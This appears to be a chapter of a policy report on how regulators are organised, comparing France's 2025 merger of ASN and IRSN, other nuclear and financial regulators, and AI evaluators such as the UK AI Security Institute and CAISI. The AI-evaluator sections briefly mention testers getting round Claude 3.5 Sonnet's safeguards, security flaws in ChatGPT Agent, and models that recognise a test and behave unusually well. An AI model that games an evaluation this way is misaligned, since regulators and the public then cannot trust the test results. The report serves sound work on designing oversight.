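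Before the Fukushima accident, two Japanese regulators examined each reactor application, first the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and then the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office. But under the commission's own guidelines, designers did not have to plan for a long loss of all electrical power, on the grounds that engineers would soon restore it. In the early 1990s the commission had asked power companies to help justify this assumption. Both regulators relied on the same industry and underestimated the same risk. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced both after the accident, also took on security and safeguards.

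Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, identified further problems in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites. People may work less carefully when they know someone else will check, and managers may take greater risks because they trust the extra protection. Hiring more guards also raises the chance of hiring a thief. All of these problems can apply to regulators. For example, each additional body with access to a site's security plans is another place from which someone could steal them.

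Separate bodies sometimes catch what others miss, or at least force them to explain themselves. In January 2018 Sweden's SSM advised the government to approve a repository for spent fuel at Forsmark. On the same day an environmental court advised against it unless the company provided more evidence that its copper canisters, which have to last for 100,000 years, would resist corrosion. The company did more work, and SSM examined the new evidence before the government approved the project in 2022. The delay was expensive and SSM did not change its mind, but the public got a fuller answer about the canisters.

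American dams provide evidence from more than one case. A 1986 law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, to give more weight to the environment and to seek recommendations from wildlife agencies. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005) that the commission then paid more attention to environmental aims, and that pressure from the wildlife agencies helped to explain the change. Those agencies had staff who cared about fish and a formal right to make recommendations, which made environmental aims harder for the commission to neglect.

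But separate agencies may answer to the same political leaders. In 1991 a federal judge found that the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which was meant to protect endangered species, had both refused to comply with laws protecting wildlife. He blamed decisions by higher authorities in the executive branch. A second regulator is a much better check if it has its own experts, publishes its advice and does not answer to the same minister.

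### A test for merging two functions

A government deciding whether to merge two functions can first check whether they cover the same sites. If they do, a merged body can make one visit instead of two and give the operator one set of instructions. Shared expertise is another reason to merge, especially in a small country. It should mean that the same person could do part of both jobs, not just that both jobs involve radiation.

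Frequent conflicts between the two aims also favour a merger, because a single chief can settle them quickly. The exception is when one aim would nearly always lose. Managers of a merged regulator could then underfund and understaff the weaker function, which would hide the conflict without properly settling it. Two regulators that argue in public are slower, but outsiders can see which aim lost and why.

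The table applies these questions to reactor safety and three other functions. The answers are judgements, and a country with very few specialists might reasonably choose differently.

| Question | Security of the reactor site | Discharges to the environment | Radiation in hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sites? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same expertise? | Partly: both need to know which equipment is vital | Partly: both estimate doses, but only one needs ecologists | Partly: doses, but not reactor engineering |
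| Frequent conflicts? | Yes, for example over access in an emergency | Sometimes, as with ventilation filters | Rarely |
| Would managers starve one? | Possible, but the two are fairly evenly matched | Likely if ministers want reactors quickly | Likely, because reactors attract more attention |
| Choice | Merge | Keep separate, with a lead regulator and public settlement of disputes | Merge only if specialists are scarce, and protect the budget |

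Britain's choices fit the table fairly well, since it merged safety with security and left discharges to the environment agencies. Sweden and the Netherlands had a better reason than Britain to include hospital radiation, because they had fewer specialists to share. The answers could be different for another technology. AI safety and security also conflict when outside testers need access to a model that the developer is trying to protect from theft.

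A statute can reduce the risk that a merged regulator leaves one of its functions short of money or staff. Parliament could give each function its own budget line and a senior official with the right to publish a dissent. It could also require the regulator to report inspections, vacancies and overdue work separately for each function. If the regulator moved ten security inspectors to reactor licensing to meet a deadline, members of Parliament would see the vacancies in the next annual report and could ask who had approved the move.

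## Joining or separating technical assessment and the licensing decision

The British, Swedish and Dutch mergers combined inspectors who regulated different risks. In 2025, France instead combined the experts who assess nuclear risks with the officials who decide what to do about them.

A licensing decision needs an estimate of the risk and a judgement about whether to accept that risk. A regulator can employ the experts who make the estimate, or take advice from a separate institute that publishes its opinion before the regulator decides.

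Suppose the operator of an old reactor wants to keep it running, and the engineers assessing it think a weld needs replacing within a year. The regulator would rather allow three years, because an earlier repair would mean shutting the reactor down in winter. If the engineers belong to a separate institute that has already published its advice, the regulator has to explain the two extra years. If they work for the regulator, a manager may talk them into writing "three years" before anyone outside sees a draft. But in-house engineers can immediately tell officials that a monthly ultrasound check would make the delay safe, while a separate institute might need a new request and several more weeks to give the same advice.

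### France's two bodies

Until the end of 2024, France had a nuclear safety authority, ASN, and a separate expert institute, IRSN. Jean-Yves Le Déaut drew up a first outline of the French system in 1998, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2023), the record of a hearing. He was then president of OPECST, an office of both chambers of parliament that assesses science and technology.

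IRSN was much larger than ASN, with about 1,800 staff to ASN's 500. IRSN's last director general, Jean-Christophe Niel, told members of parliament in October 2024 that supporting ASN took 25–30% of its resources and research took 40% (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2024). Most of the rest went on advice to ministries and to the authority that oversees nuclear safety at defence sites. ASN was therefore an important client, but IRSN did not depend on it alone.

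Typically, ASN sent IRSN an operator's file with a list of questions. IRSN's engineers questioned the operator, checked its calculations and wrote an opinion. On the hardest questions, ASN also consulted standing groups of experts. ASN then made its decision or advised the minister, and could depart from IRSN's opinion. In 2024 IRSN delivered 399 documents to ASN, including 179 expert opinions, according to ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025). IRSN published its opinions, often before ASN had decided. IRSN could not stop a reactor, but it had influence because of its knowledge and because ignoring it in public would be embarrassing.

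### The arguments over the merger

The government announced the merger in February 2023, with little warning. France was planning three pairs of large new reactors, and possibly four more pairs, as well as small reactors of unfamiliar design, and it wanted to run existing plants for 60 years or longer (ANCCLI, 2024). Ministers argued that a single authority would handle the extra applications faster and make better use of scarce specialists.

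The law's full title states its purpose as meeting the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. This gave opponents a reason to suspect that ministers cared more about speed than about the quality of advice. The stated purpose does not breach the international rule separating regulation from promotion, because the new authority, ASNR, has no duty to promote reactors.

Bernard Doroszczuk, who chaired ASN until November 2024, saw the merger as a chance to rebuild skills. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2024), he told members of parliament that France had started few nuclear projects in the previous 20 years and that expertise had not developed. A larger authority could offer more attractive careers.

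Most of the opposition came from IRSN's staff and the unions. The CGT union's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argued that the body making a decision has its own constraints and should not control the risk assessment that comes first. A separate expert can also debate the science directly with the operator and the public. Former heads of OPECST opposed the merger too, although the office itself supported a single authority in July 2023.

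The National Assembly rejected the first version of the reform in March 2023. The government tried again with a separate bill. Members deleted the bill's first article, then restored it on 12 March 2024. According to Datan (2024), a website that tracks parliamentary votes, 330 members took part in the vote to restore it, with 62% in favour and 35% against. The bill became law on 21 May.

Hubert Ott, a member of the National Assembly, argued that the absence of a major accident in France proved the value of having two bodies. This is weak evidence, because most countries with reactors have never had a major accident, and their arrangements vary widely. Japan had a separate organisation of technical experts before Fukushima, and merged it into the new regulator in 2014. Niel told the same hearing that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the standard example of an integrated regulator,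 bases 15–20% of its decisions on outside advice, and that Belgium had considered a merger and decided against it. The CGT's argument about control is stronger than Ott's, because managers can put pressure on experts whether or not an accident follows.

### How the law separates people inside one body

Parliament tried to preserve some of the old separation within ASNR. Whenever ASNR's own staff assess a case, *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (Journal officiel, 2024) requires one person to be responsible for the assessment and another for the decision, or for the draft that goes to the commissioners. ASNR's internal rules must also define how the two groups of staff divide their work on each case and how they communicate.

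This wording did not fully settle the main dispute between the two organisations. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Karine Herviou, IRSN's deputy director general for nuclear safety, said in October 2024 that they agreed on how to divide responsibilities but disagreed deeply about who would do each job. ASN wanted the same employees to be able to do assessments one day and prepare decisions the next. IRSN's staff largely refused. They considered preparing decisions a separate profession, because it means weighing the expert's opinion against the operator's proposals and other concerns.

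The law allows ASN's version because it requires different people to assess and decide a given case, but lets them change roles between cases. An engineer could assess a pump in March and draft a decision about a valve in April. That would make the job more varied and help decision-makers understand the engineering. But an engineer who hopes to move into decision-making may be reluctant to contradict the people already doing it.

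The two groups also have the same boss. In April 2025, different deputies ran oversight and expertise, but all of them reported to the director general, Olivier Gupta, who had previously held that post at ASN.

### When the public sees the experts' opinion

ASNR must publish the results of its in-house assessments and the opinions of its standing expert groups. By default, the law requires it to publish them at the same time as its decision, but ASNR can choose another time, for example to help the public take part. Gupta told OPECST in May 2025 that ASNR publishes them with the decision except in long reviews, where successive opinions appear before the final decision, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 208* (2025).

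The public can therefore still compare the advice with the decision, but in shorter cases only when it is too late to influence the decision. In the weld example, a local resident would learn that the experts wanted a repair within a year only on the day ASNR allowed three years. The resident could then go to court or complain to a member of parliament.

Publishing before the licensing decision also makes it hard for an institute to soften its opinion to suit the regulator. In-house experts know that their conclusions will appear next to their employer's decision, so they and the officials both have a reason to remove any awkward differences before publication. Sometimes this will improve the assessment because the officials have noticed a mistake, but an outsider who sees only the final versions cannot tell whether the officials corrected an error or removed a warning.

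The standing groups provide a partial check. Their members include academics, foreign regulators, civil society representatives, and staff of ASNR and the operators concerned. A group can disagree publicly with ASNR's experts, but it works from the reports those experts write, so it may never learn of a problem that their assessment leaves out.

### The security work that stayed outside

While the law merged safety expertise with safety decisions, it moved some of IRSN's security experts elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), a public research organisation, became the employer of IRSN staff who advised the state on four subjects:

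- safety and radiation protection at defence sites;
- the security of nuclear installations, and of shipments of nuclear material or radioactive sources;
- non-proliferation, and the national accounts of nuclear material;
- the ban on chemical weapons.

The law seconds these employees to the defence minister for three years, with a right to renew, and they do not necessarily work at the CEA. ASNR and the minister must sign an agreement on sharing information and helping each other. ASNR's one remaining security job is to check that hospitals, factories and other users protect their radiation sources against theft and sabotage.

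Before the merger, IRSN could study a pump's vulnerability to both flooding and sabotage within one organisation. The CGT argued for keeping that arrangement because safety and security experts start from different events but have to make their protective measures compatible. The merger brought safety experts closer to the officials who decide on safety but moved them further from security experts. Britain, by contrast, put safety and security inspectors in the same regulator.

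There are reasonable grounds for the French choice, because security experts handle secrets about possible attacks and an authority that has to publish its assessments may not be the best place for these experts. But ASNR may not hear about a security measure that makes an accident harder to deal with unless its agreement with the defence minister works well.

### ASNR's first two years

ASNR opened on 1 January 2025 with 2,085 staff, including 325 inspectors, and a budget of €380 million, including income from its own services. IRSN's work supplying workers with about 1.5 million radiation badges a year went to the CEA. The founders kept other changes small at first. Only about 30 of roughly 2,000 jobs were due to change, and the two organisations' technical departments continued side by side.

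Staff representatives at both organisations disliked the transitional plan. According to Doroszczuk, one staff body wanted to postpone the reform until 2026, while the other thought the plan did not go far or fast enough.

Experienced staff were already leaving. Niel reported that resignations from IRSN rose by 40% between 2023 and 2024, and 17% of those resigning were managers, a higher share than in earlier years. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of employees with one year's service doubled, while the number with 15 to 19 years fell. Some of that change predates the merger announcement, so the merger cannot be the only cause.

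In May 2025, Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's president, reported much better staffing figures. He said about 12 of 2,100 posts were vacant and only four employees had left in the first quarter, compared with about 12 a quarter before the government announced the reform. He credited a new pay scale and the €15 million that the law had required IRSN to spend on raises in 2024. These figures are encouraging, but ASNR can fill a post and still lose much of the knowledge that went with it, for example if a new graduate replaces an engineer who has spent 18 years studying one type of steel.

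After a leak at the Flamanville 1 reactor, staff on call decided not to open ASNR's full crisis centre. The leak was small, so the decision may well have been right, but Abadie said the incident had shown that former ASN and IRSN staff had different habits. ASNR concluded that it needed clearer rules for partly opening the centre.

The deeper reorganisation took longer. In a March 2026 editorial, *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, Gupta says that ASNR agreed principles for reorganising its technical departments in June 2025 and planned to present a fuller design to staff representatives in spring 2026. The ethics committee began work only in December 2025, and ASNR had yet to set up its scientific council. For at least its first year, then, ASNR was mostly two organisations under one management, so its early record provides little evidence of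 how a fully merged body would treat inconvenient advice.

Parliament will rely heavily on ASNR's own account. The law required ASNR to give OPECST a first report on the reform by July 2025 and a second by July 2026, and to estimate the staff and money it would need over five years. ASNR must also present its research programmes to OPECST every year and send it the annual safety report before publication. A team of foreign regulators is due to review ASNR in 2027. The team could usefully compare draft assessments with the published versions to see how often they changed, in which direction and why.

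### AI evaluators that cannot block a release

Britain and the United States already have public bodies that assess frontier AI, but neither country has a licensor that must act on their advice. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can test a model before or after release if the developer gives it access, report problems to the developer and the government, and publish some of its results. It has no legal power to demand access, order a fix or delay a release. The government said in 2024 that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and was not responsible for developers' release decisions.

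The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The department renamed and refocused it in June 2025. CAISI can make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, assess foreign models, and write voluntary guidelines. It cannot block a release, but it answers to the Commerce Secretary, as do the officials who put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer may therefore hesitate to refuse CAISI access.

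Critics say that an evaluator without power to block a release is a weak check on developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that voluntary access was not enough and that testing needed legal backing. A developer can refuse access, allow too little time or release the model despite a bad result. It is most likely to do so when it is in a hurry, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

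The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In November, about four weeks after the public could use the model, they reported that the British testers had routinely got around the safeguards they tried. Other models of the time had the same weakness, and this one was much less capable than today's, so the finding does not show that the release was a mistake. But no official had to decide whether the weakness was acceptable, and the public could not read about it before the release.

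Voluntary testing can still work well when a repair is cheap. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that attackers could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Engineers may also speak more openly to an evaluator that cannot punish their employer. However, postponing a major release for three months would cost a developer far more than repairing a software flaw.

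The French case suggests that the evaluator does not need the power to block. IRSN had no such power, but ASN had to have IRSN's opinion before deciding. Britain could do something similar by setting up a licensor that must consider the AI Security Institute's findings. The institute would need a legal right of access to models and some protection from the minister who currently controls it. If it published its opinion before the licensor decided, it could continue to concentrate on testing.

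### Private assessors in Illinois and California

A government can also leave assessment to private firms. Illinois's SB 315 does this by having independent auditors help oversee frontier developers. An auditor can check, for example, whether a company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. If the company promised too few tests, it could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Illinois does not license models, so no state official has to approve a release after reading an auditor's findings.

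California's SB 813 gives private assessors a larger role. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in spring 2025, the state attorney general would approve private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. These would set standards for developers and certify those that met them. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the developer could use the certificate in its defence. Certification would be voluntary, but the legal protection would give companies a strong reason to seek it.

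This version puts assessment and decision in the same private organisation. The attorney general would decide which organisations could issue certificates, but would not review each model. A state without many AI experts could start such a scheme fairly quickly, and the organisations could update their standards faster than a legislature can. The main danger is that developers would look for the most lenient organisation. If one required 90 days of testing and another required 30, the stricter one could lose its customers. The attorney general would need to compare their standards and withdraw approval from any organisation whose standards became too lenient.

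The 2025 text of Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out an AI audit that state law requires. The agency would publish information about the auditors and give people a way to report misconduct. This is closer to registration than to licensing. It would help the state trace a bad auditor, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor could detect hidden dangerous capabilities in a model.

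Private assessors could also work under a public licensor. A developer would submit an approved firm's report with its application. The licensor would check it and make the decision, so it would need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor report. The licensor could choose the firm for each case so that developers could not pick a lenient one, but the firm's independence would also depend on who pays it.

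### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the assessment itself further, into specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation. A specification sets out what to test and how to measure it. The infrastructure includes the computers, secure rooms and software that testers need. Evaluation means running the tests on a particular model and interpreting the results.

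A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons shows how the three might fit together. One body would specify which tasks the test covers and how many times a tester must try to get past the safeguards. Another would maintain a secure computing facility where the developer could supply the model without exposing its weights to theft. Evaluators would then run the test and report how often the model gave dangerous help. An evaluator under pressure to finish could not quietly cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100, because a separate body would have set it. Several evaluators could also share one expensive facility.

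French law is based on the premise that different people should assess and decide, even within one organisation, because a decision-maker's concerns can influence an assessment. The same reasoning applies to someone who writes a test for an AI model and wants the model to pass.

IRSN, France's former nuclear safety institute, spent 40% of its resources on research, and the CGT, a French trade union confederation, argued that experts judge better when they do research themselves. AI evaluators who only run other people's tests might not notice when a model recognises a test and behaves unusually well. The assessment and licensing bodies should therefore exchange staff, and evaluators should be free to add their own tests.

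The other difficulty is coordination. ASN and IRSN argued over a single boundary, between assessing and preparing decisions, and Herviou said that many employees who worked at that boundary had resigned. Dividing the work in three creates more boundaries, and licensing adds another, because someone still has to decide whether to grant the licence. Suppose a model fails a test and the developer blames a fault in the computing facility. The facility's operator blames an ambiguous specification, and the evaluator wants to repeat the test. Unless the licensor can settle the dispute by a fixed date, the application could stall for weeks with nobody clearly responsible.

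The division would probably work best if a public body wrote the specifications and ran the facility, and several evaluators used both. Before each decision, the licensor would publish the evaluator's findings, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the model or train it to pass the test. Publishing them two weeks ahead would give outside experts enough time to point out an obvious gap. A merged regulator like ASNR could follow the same rule, which would restore much of what France lost when IRSN stopped publishing its own opinions.

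The table compares three ways of organising assessment for an AI licensor. The first follows ASNR, the second follows France before 2025, and the third is a hypothetical scheme that adds a public licensor to private assessment.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | Who decides | What is published | If assessor and decider disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged regulator | The regulator's own experts | Its commissioners, or officials acting for them | The assessment, usually on the same day as the decision | Managers can settle it privately before publication, so outsiders may see only the agreed version |
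| A regulator and a separate public institute | The institute | The regulator | The institute's opinion, often before the decision | The regulator can overrule the institute, but has to defend its reasons against an opinion that is already public |
| Private assessors and a public licensor | An approved firm | The licensor | Whatever the statute requires, ideally the firm's report with dangerous details removed | The licensor can reject the report or order another, provided it has enough expertise to find the fault |

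## Fees, staff and the influence of the licensed companies

Whoever pays a licensor's experts may gain influence over their conclusions, whether the experts work inside the licensor or at a separate institute. The money can come from taxpayers, the licensed companies or both.

### Taxes, hourly charges and levies

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so ministers can cut off its money but developers can't. A regulator that charges by the hour bills each company for the time officials spend on it. Under a levy, every licensed company pays a set amount or a share of its revenue, even in a year when the regulator does little work on its case.

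The British and American nuclear regulators, ONR and the NRC, get most of their money from industry. The table uses spending figures from ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) and the NRC's enacted budget for the 2026 financial year, from its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

| | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), 2025/26 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 2026 |
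|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £105.7 million | $971.5 million |
| From industry | £98.5 million, 93% of income | $818.9 million, 84% of the budget |
| Staff, full-time equivalent | 658 | 2,802 |
| Cost per head | About £161,000 | About $347,000 |

Cost per head is total cost divided by the number of staff, so it includes offices, computers and contractors. The median ONR employee received £87,184 in pay and benefits, little more than half the cost per head.

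ONR charges companies according to the time its staff record. ONR's *How we charge for nuclear regulation* gives an example in which costs total £50 million: £30 million for direct work, £10 million for overheads, and £10 million for contracts and other items bought for particular customers. A company that takes up 20% of the staff's time pays £6 million for the work and £2 million towards overheads. If its own contracts cost £4 million, its bill is £12 million. ONR calculates separate charges for safety, security, safeguards and transport, so a merged regulator can still show what it spends on each.

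The NRC charges companies by the hour for specific work, such as reviewing an application, and also charges them annual fees. For 2026 it expected $188.2 million from fees for specific work and $630.6 million from annual fees, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The hourly rate is roughly the cost of the staff who do the specific work, including their share of overheads, divided by the hours they are likely to spend on it. The rate rose from $318 to $337, mainly because the agency had about 121 fewer of these staff. A regulator that loses expert staff may therefore charge companies more per hour.

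Hourly charges make a company with a complicated application pay for the extra work. But they discourage companies from asking for advice early, when a design is still cheap to change. Congress has reduced this problem for new types of reactor. Their applicants pay a lower rate, $154 an hour according to the NRC, and taxpayers cover the overheads it leaves out.

### Who sets the fee and who can cut it

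British ministers make the regulations that allow the ONR to charge fees. They must first consult the ONR and others, as the UK government explained when it proposed fees for safeguards work. Both Houses of Parliament approved *The Health and Safety and Nuclear (Fees) Regulations 2022*. A minister also approves the ONR's annual plan, but the ONR calculates the bills. A company can dispute its bill, first with the ONR's finance director and then with its senior leadership, whose decision is final. The ONR cannot give one company a discount at the others' expense, so neither a minister nor a licensee has an easy way to reduce a particular bill after an awkward inspection.

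Under this system, the ONR can charge only what it spends, so it cannot build up working capital, and it warns that late payments could disrupt its regulatory work. It has borrowed from the Department for Work and Pensions for capital investment, and in July the two were discussing with the energy department how to transfer the repayments. Although the ONR gets 93% of its income from industry, it may therefore still need a minister's help to fund investments such as new computers. The ONR is reviewing its funding, and the promised right to keep surpluses would reduce this dependence.

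Congress decides each year how much the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can spend, even though the law requires the agency to recover nearly all of that from industry in fees, apart from the cost of certain excluded activities. For 2027 the agency requested $892.3 million, which is $79.1 million less than in 2026. Licensees would pay about $62.7 million less in fees, while taxpayers would save only $16.5 million. Cutting the budget of a regulator funded this way therefore mostly saves money for the companies it regulates.

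The White House can also influence individual fees. To carry out President Trump's May 2025 order, the NRC set fixed caps on fees for many reviews from 17 August 2026, but left the matching deadlines to a later rule. Annual fees must cover most of what service fees don't, so other licensees could end up paying when a review costs more than its cap.

### An AI licensor with five licensees

Suppose an AI licensor has five licensees and 400 staff, at a cost of £180,000 per employee, somewhat more than at the ONR. It needs £72 million a year. If a licensee that pays 40% of this leaves, the licensor loses £28.8 million a year, enough to employ 160 people.

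How much this matters depends on how the licensor divides the bill among the companies. The table is based on an assumed combined revenue of £60 billion for the five companies, including £24 billion for the largest and £3 billion for the smallest.

| Method | Largest company pays | Smallest company pays | If the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | £14.4 million | £14.4 million | The other four pay £18 million each |
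| Levy on revenue | £28.8 million | £3.6 million | The rate rises from 0.12% to 0.2%, and the smallest pays £6 million |
| Levy with a reserve of £36 million | £28.8 million once the reserve is full | £3.6 million once the reserve is full | The reserve covers the loss for 15 months |

A levy is fairer than a flat fee, which costs the smallest company four times as much. But a levy also makes the licensor more dependent on its largest licensee, so losing a large company would do more damage. A reserve would give the licensor time to raise the rate or reduce its staff after such a loss. Collecting an extra 10% a year would take five years to fill the reserve, so the government might have to provide the first instalment.

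Parliament should set the licensor's budget first, and the levy should only divide that cost among the companies. If the licensor could keep 0.12% of what the companies earned, it would receive more money by approving a popular model than by refusing it.

American banking shows the danger of relying on a few large payers. Before 2008 some US banks could choose their federal regulator by changing the type of charter they held, and the regulators depended on fees from the banks they supervised. Washington Mutual provided 12–15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. A Senate investigation found that the agency had identified serious problems with the bank's mortgage lending for years without forcing it to fix them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. The investigators also blamed the agency's deferential culture, so fees were probably not the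 only reason it failed to act.

If an AI company needed a licence to serve customers in a country, wherever it had its offices, it could escape the fee only by giving up that market, which would weaken any threat to leave. A licence that covered only training would be easier to avoid, because the company could train its next model abroad.

### Information, careers and a shared outlook

Companies can influence a regulator without controlling its budget. They decide what information it sees, offer its staff better-paid jobs, carry out checks on its behalf and spend more time with its officials than anyone else does.

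AI evaluators already depend on companies for access to their models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant this access under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one. Even with a legal right of access, officials would need to know which records to ask for.

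The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes staff more lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later moved to private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. But a 2016 study by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit-rating analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. The findings may differ because the lawyers wanted to impress a whole profession, while the analysts had a particular employer to please. AI evaluators may be more like the analysts, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

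Officials can come to share the outlook of the companies they regulate without expecting a reward. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks and avoided disagreement. An official who spends every week with a bank's managers may start to regard their assumptions as common sense. Officials at an AI licensor might likewise accept that a three-month delay is unthinkable because everyone they meet at the companies thinks so.

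### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. Boeing paid and managed the employees who checked parts of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

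A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot considered the delay catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Some Boeing employees acting for the agency knew about safety concerns but did not pass them on. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request.

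The FAA had a reasonable argument for delegating. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation. Congress kept delegation in its December 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with the company and the agency's inspectors alternating weeks.

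An AI licensor would probably have to delegate too, because developers have the computers and know their models best. It could apply the same protections by approving the employees who run dangerous-capability tests and letting them contact its own evaluators directly. It could also repeat a random sample of the tests, so that a company could not predict which results it would check.

### Rating agencies paid by issuers

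Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to assess the risk. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the agency whose view it liked best. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that more than 90% of the top ratings given to securities backed by subprime mortgages in 2006 and 2007 had since fallen to junk, the level for risky investments.

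Payment was only part of the explanation, because the agencies also used models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Companies issuing ordinary bonds had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s without a comparable collapse. But thousands of companies issue bonds, while a few large banks brought in most of the mortgage business, so losing one bank cost an agency far more than losing one company. AI assessors would have even fewer customers than the agencies had for mortgage ratings.

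Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think this is the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators. They would accept industry money for shared testing equipment, but want other sources to fund the standards that define a safe model. They warn that a board with a majority of public members can come to favour industry if those members' interests change. One proposed model for such a board is FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers.

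An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how assessors are paid can help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave a random group of factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to random rechecks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Congress considered a similar system for assigning rating agencies and told the SEC to study it, but the SEC never adopted it.

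### Supervisors who stay with one company

Inspectors can rely less on a company's reports if they see its work every day. The NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They attend daily meetings, read maintenance records and can walk into the control room at night. A yearly inspection might confirm that the plant has a good procedure for repairing pumps, but a resident can notice that the night shift skips a step or that the list of unfinished repairs gets longer every month.

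In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people, each assigned exclusively to one of the eight most important banking groups. The teams receive daily and weekly figures, meet managers regularly and can ask for almost any document. Some banks reduce risky positions just before a quarterly report and rebuild them afterwards, which only more frequent figures can show.

Supervisors who are constantly present can still miss a problem or fail to act on it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Resident inspectors had missed the damage for years. The NRC had also let the plant delay an inspection, a decision the NRC's inspector general attributed largely to concern about the owner's costs. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, but the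 Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank act.

Familiarity also makes capture more likely, so regulators limit how long inspectors stay with one company. The NRC has generally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site. A new inspector may question what a predecessor had come to accept, but needs months to learn how the plant works. Replacing one member of a team at a time preserves some of that knowledge. Supervisors can also examine the same issue at every company at once, which makes it easier to see when one team has become too lenient.

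Peter Wills made a detailed case for supervising AI developers in this way in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). He would give supervisors wide access to information and the power to delay, change or reverse a model's release. Supporters argue that companies can learn to pass predictable tests, that AI systems are hard to understand from outside, and that risks can change quickly between releases. Evaluators who arrive just before release would miss a developer's earlier internal use of a model, but a permanent team could read the records of what the model did. Wills recommends moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and having outsiders review their work.

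The cost looks manageable while there are few frontier developers. Five teams of 20 people would use a quarter of the hypothetical licensor's staff and £18 million of its £72 million budget. A stronger objection is that there are established measures of risk for banks and reactors, while AI companies and officials still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Supervisors would need more judgement, and outsiders would find it harder to tell good judgement from leniency, especially since much of the evidence would be confidential. The teams would also be a target for spies, though they could reduce that danger by examining models on the companies' premises instead of taking copies away.

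### Competing for staff

None of these arrangements works if the regulator cannot hire people who understand the technology. The UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. In the United States, the general limit on federal salaries in 2026 is just under $200,000, which restricts what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can offer. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. That was a senior post, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

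Staff numbers are also very unequal. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees. An evaluator does not need as many people as a developer, because it checks models rather than building and selling them. But if only three people at a licensor can examine a model's safeguards against misuse, a single resignation could delay every application.

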